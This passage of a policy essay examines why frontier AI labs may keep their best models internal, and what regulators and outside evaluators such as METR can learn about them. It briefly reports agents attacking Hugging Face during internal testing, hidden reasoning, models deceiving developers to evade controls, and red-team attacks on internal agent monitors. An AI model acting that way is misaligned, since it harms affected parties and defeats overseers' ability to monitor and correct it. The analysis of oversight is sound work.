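However, a lab can compete with an open-weight rival without releasing its best model, because it only needs to sell something better than the free alternative. Kimi K3 gave Anthropic a reason to keep selling Fable 5, but not to release the stronger Model 2. Three weeks after Kimi K3's launch, OpenAI still delayed Astra. Open-weight competition therefore limits how old a lab's products can be, but the lab's internal models can be further ahead.

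### What weakens the pressure to release

A government can hold back a model regardless of what the lab wants. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

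Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. It said that this standard would require the government to stop almost all new releases. Officials later let both models return.

If the government holds back only one lab, that lab's rivals gain customers and feel less pressure to release anything new. If it holds back every lab, each can wait without losing customers to the others. The White House moved towards holding back every lab when it asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that "constant leapfrogging" between labs had driven AI's rapid progress until then. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, warned that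 restricting access departed from the strategy for beating China.

The US government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to Arab News. A lab could refuse, but the June order gives it a reason to take part. Vetting by itself probably adds weeks rather than years, and it does not bind Chinese developers. During a long delay, American labs would lose customers to open-weight models instead of to each other.

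The labs have also talked about slowing down together. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed that leading companies coordinate to give safety work time to catch up, starting with independent evaluators inside each lab. KSL's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. In July, senior staff from several labs had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is evidence that people inside the labs feel the pressure the game describes.

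The September pledges concern how fast labs develop models, so a lab could honor the pledges and still release everything it builds. They weaken the pressure to release only indirectly, because a lab that expects its rivals to slow down has less reason to fear being overtaken while it tests a model for longer. The pledges are also loose, and President Trump dismissed the danger that prompted them as a "HOAX".

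Shared worries about safety can have the same effect without any promises. If two labs both conclude that their newest models are unsafe to sell, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly did in November, neither gains much from releasing first. Something like this has already happened with hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that both companies now give their least restricted models only to vetted users. Competition has not pushed either company to sell those abilities to everyone. They lose few sales by holding back, and a serious attack would do them great harm.

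The pressure to release is also weak when few labs are near the top. In June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic were in that position. Google's best model on Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about six points, or five months, behind them. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept their newest models internal that month, no other company could have offered customers a model as good.

Suppose each leading lab has an 80% chance of withholding its model, independently of the others. The chance that all of them withhold is 64% with two labs and 33% with five. Real labs watch each other and face the same government, so their decisions are not independent, which makes it more likely that they all withhold.

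Some companies also own part of a rival. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold stakes in Anthropic, and that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. Such an owner loses less when customers choose the other lab's model, so it has somewhat less reason to release its own quickly.

### Competition law

Labs that agreed to withhold their models might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which prohibits companies from agreeing to restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as one for cooperative research, offer only partial protection.

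On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the response to Amodei's essay. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains that they object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself. A few supportive replies on one day are weak evidence of a binding agreement, and the plaintiffs would have to prove more than a shared opinion among the chief executives.

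An agreement to keep finished models off the market would probably be harder to defend legally than an agreement to slow training, because customers would lose a product that already existed. The aicentral article mentions an argument that even Project Glasswing could break the law, since its members share information and get exclusive access to Mythos Preview. The law is unclear partly because in December 2024 the US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

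Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. A waiver would make joint safety work easier, but if it also covered release dates, the leading labs could use it to protect their position. The French developer Mistral has already accused some incumbents of using the moment to push for rules that favour them. Chinese state media said much the same about China, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei's essay mentions widening the American lead.

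The law therefore supports competition where labs would have to agree with each other to withhold their models. It does little when labs decide separately to withhold because they want the research advantage or fear their own models. It also doesn't stop the government from delaying every lab's release.

### When research is worth more than sales

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether labs would release models that can automate AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The sample was small and not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

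The two sides mostly disagreed about which pressure would be stronger. Twelve participants mentioned that a released model would help competitors, and ten that serving customers uses chips the lab needs for research. Ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment. "Holding a model back is expensive", said one startup founder, who thought researchers overestimated the chance of secrecy. A researcher at a frontier lab added that labs know little about most fields outside AI, so they can gain more by selling their models to people who know those fields.

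One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, each dollar of computing would produce ten dollars' worth of research, while Anthropic took in just under seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. Research would then be the better use of chips, even for a lab whose rival was selling a comparable model. In the game, g would rise above 4, and a rival's release would no longer lead the lab to release its own model.

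Competition could start to discourage release if research becomes worth more than sales. At present, a lab that withholds its best model risks losing customers. But if research were worth more, a lab that used its chips to serve customers would risk falling behind a rival that used them for research. Competitors as close as they are now would then push the lab to keep its chips, and perhaps its best model, for itself.

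Labs were not at that point in 2026. Anthropic's models could not yet do its research without human supervision, and a six-month hold would have cost the company several billion dollars. Under those conditions, competition is likely to keep most holds to a few months, except holds on narrow abilities that labs consider too dangerous to sell.

Competition would probably stop pushing labs to release their strongest models once research is clearly worth more than sales. Labs would still need money for chips, and open-weight developers would keep overtaking old products, so the labs would still release something. But they could choose weaker models, just good enough to beat what customers could get elsewhere. Followers would still have new models to learn from, but those models could be much further behind the ones the labs use themselves.

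## What outsiders can know about models that stay internal

If labs sell models that are only just good enough to beat the competition, outsiders can no longer judge the frontier by what is on sale. They have to rely on what the labs tell them, leaks, and legally required reports. By late 2026 these sources had revealed a fair amount about the internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the labs controlled most of that information.

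### What a release reveals

Once a model is publicly available, anyone can pay to test it on tasks the developer didn't choose. Within weeks, customers learn how well it handles long, messy work. Its price and speed roughly indicate how large it is and what it costs to run.

| Source of information | General release | Restricted release | Internal-only deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Anyone can run them | Partners and invited testers can | Only testers the lab admits can |
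| User reports | Many, and public | Few, and subject to the lab's terms | Staff opinions, if they get out |
| Price and speed | Public | Sometimes public | Unknown |
| System card | Usual | Possible, as with Claude Mythos Preview | Rare, though a risk report may mention the model |

A developer can still publish documents about a model it doesn't release, but outsiders cannot check them. Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2's coding ability looked much less convincing after CAISI tested the model on an unpublished benchmark, which nobody outside Z.ai could have done if the company had kept the model internal.

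### Misjudging the pace

Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are counted. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

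Outside forecasters would notice an acceleration late. Suppose a lab holds every model for six months and improves by 15 ECI points a year, so its products are 7.5 points behind its best internal model. If its pace then doubles, its products will be 15 points behind six months later, but they will still have been improving at the old rate because the lab built all of them before the change. A forecaster who extends the public trend would underestimate both the current level of the lab's internal models and how fast they are improving.

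Governments may also underestimate the pace of AI progress and act on that mistake, for example by assuming they have years to write rules. They may also think that foreign developers have nearly caught up, since holding models back shrinks the measured lag. The American and British testing bodies are less prone to these errors because labs have given them early access to some models, while other governments mostly see only what customers see.

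Followers have to set targets months before they finish a model. A follower may plan a training run to beat the best product on sale and succeed, only for the leader to release a better model that it had kept internal all along. The follower might have chosen a larger run or a different method if it had known about that model.

### What labs publish about their own models

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are the fullest regular account a lab gives of its internal models. The August 2026 edition disclosed Model 2. But thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the edition covered events only up to 15 July, and by the end of October Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models. METR's report disclosed those two, along with an unreleased model from 2022.

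The company also decides how to word its findings. The public edition put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private edition said its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers the more reassuring side of an uncertain estimate. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

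Results from unreleased models, such as OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, are easier to check, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who publishes it. A correct proof shows that a model can do something at least once, but outsiders can learn little about reliability or cost from a collection of successes. The published proofs could look the same whether a model solved 700 problems out of 1,000 or 700 out of 100,000.

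### Leaks and whistleblowers

Leaks can reveal what a lab would rather not publish. The public first read about Mythos in a leaked draft, and anonymous sources told Axios in November that labs were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. Reporters usually can't test the models their sources describe. Leaks also come at unpredictable times, so they can't replace regular measurement.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These provisions do not cover talking to a journalist, and a researcher who merely thinks the public underestimates the company's lead would probably have nothing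 to report under them.

### Evaluators with inside access

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most in-depth outside study of a lab's internal progress published so far. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, computing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything in it that was not already public.

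METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

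There is some reason to trust METR, which takes no payment from the labs, though they give it free access to models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. An evaluator too dependent on a lab's goodwill would have been unlikely to write that. Still, METR can see only what a lab agrees to show it, and the lab can decline the next review.

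Such reviews can also reveal things the lab has missed. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). During the review, METR's questions helped Anthropic discover that its staff had misunderstood one another about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Most of these assessments concern one company, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each developer and published a joint report after the developers approved what it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model, so developers that keep taking part have no incentive to withhold a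 model to avoid scrutiny.

Evaluators can also study a lab's controls. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October 2026, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Such exercises reveal little about how far ahead a lab is, but they test whether its internal use is as safe as it claims.

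Amodei's September proposal would go further by placing outside evaluators inside labs more or less permanently, and Altman has supported giving them access like an employee's. Permanent evaluators can notice a new model when staff start using it, rather than at their next visit. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR's assessment was separate from that commitment but illustrates why it is a good idea. Whether it works will depend on what the evaluators may publish, since if labs could redact without limit, permanent access would inform the evaluators much better than the public.

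### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that labs normally guard as a trade secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* showed how good the company's models had become at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

The measure is the loss already described for distillation, applied to text the model has not seen. At each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

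log-perplexity = the average of −log p

and a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code. The third column below is the typical probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
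| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model, not named | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects the next step to be about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, or a little smaller. He expects it to bring further transformative abilities, but he doesn't know which, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. He also wants them to agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them, which in practice would mean before internal use.

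Outsiders can learn more from the disclosure about the trend across models than about any one model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and rapid gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. The graph also shows an internal model some way ahead of GPT-6.2. An outsider with only product benchmarks would have had trouble distinguishing better pretraining from better reasoning methods, and would not have seen the internal model.

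Perplexity has serious limits, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. It doesn't capture what happens after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models far more capable without lowering perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements may matter more as models approach it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve partly reflects how perplexity was measured. OpenAI concedes that its sample is small, and during the period it changed how it splits text into tokens, which may affect the early figures.

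Different ways of splitting text also make labs hard to compare. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average four bytes of text, while model B has a loss of 0.66 with tokens of three bytes. B seems better. Converting to bits per byte gives

A: 0.80 ÷ (4 × 0.693) = 0.289

B: 0.66 ÷ (3 × 0.693) = 0.317

so A predicts the same text better. The labs would also have to use the same text, and OpenAI's sample is private. Microsoft got permission to use it and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft splits text the same way as OpenAI, so in this one case the figures are directly comparable.

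OpenAI alone chose the text, the models and the date of publication. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Followers may also have been able to use them to decide what to work on. If most of OpenAI's recent gains came from pretraining, a follower that had put nearly all its resources into reinforcement learning might reconsider. But the graph doesn't describe OpenAI's methods, so the follower would still have to work them out.

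Pachocki also attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. An outsider who saw only the gains might have attributed them entirely to AI.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other labs at the time. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains equivalent figures for Anthropic. He argues that OpenAI's decision to publish shows the numbers can't be very sensitive. That doesn't quite follow, since OpenAI says it accepted a downside to publishing. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason not to publish. After its stock listing, it was in a quiet period until 14 December, and investors could have asked why an important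 number was missing from its prospectus.

### What the law requires

The public debate behind California's SB 53 began with the same problem. In March 2025, experts advising the state compared AI with tobacco and energy, where companies had known more than the public about the harm they caused. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* says the group's draft recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reports. The law, in force since January 2026, includes all of these except a requirement for outside evaluation.

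California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly than most laws do. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their models internally. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

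New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act mainly governs models that a company places on the European market. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they don't have to submit the main report until the model goes on the market.

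| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reads it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | The same office | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE, internal use | Much as in California | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Much as in California |
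| RAISE, incidents | A safety incident | The same New York office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A model that meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU Code, model report | Placing the model on the market | The Commission's AI Office | By the time of release, with short extensions |
| EU Code, incidents | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

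The public sees little of this. California exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public records law, and lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions. European officials must also keep confidential information secret, and the Code requires public summaries only when needed to deal with the risk.

None of these rules requires a lab to tell the public that it has a better model than the one it sells. The California summaries concern danger, so a lab could comply without saying how far ahead its internal model is or how much that model speeds up research. The state's equivalent of a system card is due only when a company makes a model available to someone else.

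California's definition of an incident leaves another gap. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The hidden reasoning that employees described to Axios might qualify, but the company would be the first to decide whether it did.

The main uncertainty in Europe is whether the AI Act covers a model that is never sold. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only runs experiments may fall outside the Act, but one that writes training data for a commercial model is harder to classify, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out arguments on both sides. The Commission might therefore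 have no clear right to a report on an American lab's research model, even if that model were much stronger than the lab's European products suggest.

### Oversight that starts before release

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing shortly before release is not an adequate way to manage risk. Its proposal would have made internal use the starting point. Thieves can steal an internal model, staff can misuse it, and the model may act against its developer's wishes while doing the developer's research. Testing just before release comes too late to address these risks, and it doesn't happen at all if the lab never releases the model.

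Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research made a similar case three months later. They recommended that labs apply their safety policies before internal deployment, control which people and systems can use a model, and set up a board to oversee that use. They also wanted labs to share selected information with governments, which could then prepare for an accident or a sudden advance. These measures matter most when a lab reserves its model for research, because there is no upcoming launch to prompt a discussion of them.

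OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so the danger METR described is no longer hypothetical. But the incident supports early safety oversight more clearly than publishing how far ahead a lab is, because a regulator needs to know what an agent can access and how it is controlled even if the model is no better than a rival's product.

### Informing a regulator without helping followers

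Anthropic's fear of helping other developers go faster is a serious reason for redacting METR's report. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish says that speeding up other developers would make the risks worse, but also that the details are commercially sensitive. Both motives could be sincere, but the public can't tell how much of the secrecy serves safety.

The argument is much stronger for some facts than for others. The ranking below is a judgement based on the earlier evidence about what an announcement reveals.

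| Fact | What a regulator could judge from it | Help to a follower that learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first internal use | The holding time | Very little |
| Scores of the best internal model | The distance between internal and public models | Some, as a sign of which abilities to pursue |
| Estimated research multiplier | How fast that distance may grow | Little |
| Log-perplexity over time | The pace of pretraining | Some, as a sign of where gains come from |
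| Methods and experimental results | Whether the other figures are credible | A great deal |

A lab could report the first four to a regulator regularly and let an evaluator inspect the last on the lab's premises, without taking copies. METR's arrangement with Anthropic already resembles this. The public report gives the growth rate on Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models, while most of the evidence about causes stays private. But nothing obliges them to continue, and no public authority has the right to ask for the information. thezvi repeats a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would give legislators the evidence but also show it to many more people.

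Labs can protect some information by delaying its publication. If followers are about six months behind, they should learn little from a score published a year after a lab first measured it. Forecasters could still use the score to correct the historical record and check whether previously published figures were misleading. It would come too late to warn anyone about the current model, so the regulator would need it immediately.

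California's emergency office is due to publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027. Combining figures from several labs offers limited protection when only two or three companies are at the frontier, because their competitors can often guess which one a figure describes.

Outsiders who hold labs' internal information also become targets for theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government office that held every lab's internal scores and methods would attract more capable thieves, which is a good reason for labs to send it only the results it needs and keep the methods themselves.

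Reports also take staff time. The assessment at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and drew heavily on two employees whom METR considered the company's best-informed on the subject. That is a small burden for a company of Anthropic's size, and California's revenue threshold spares smaller developers most of the work. A long report can also be out of date by the time it arrives. If the frontier gained 30 ECI points a year, twice the earlier pace, it would gain 7.5 between quarterly reports, nearly as much as the measured gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. A short notice whenever staff begin to use a clearly stronger model would take the lab less work than another full report and reach the regulator sooner.
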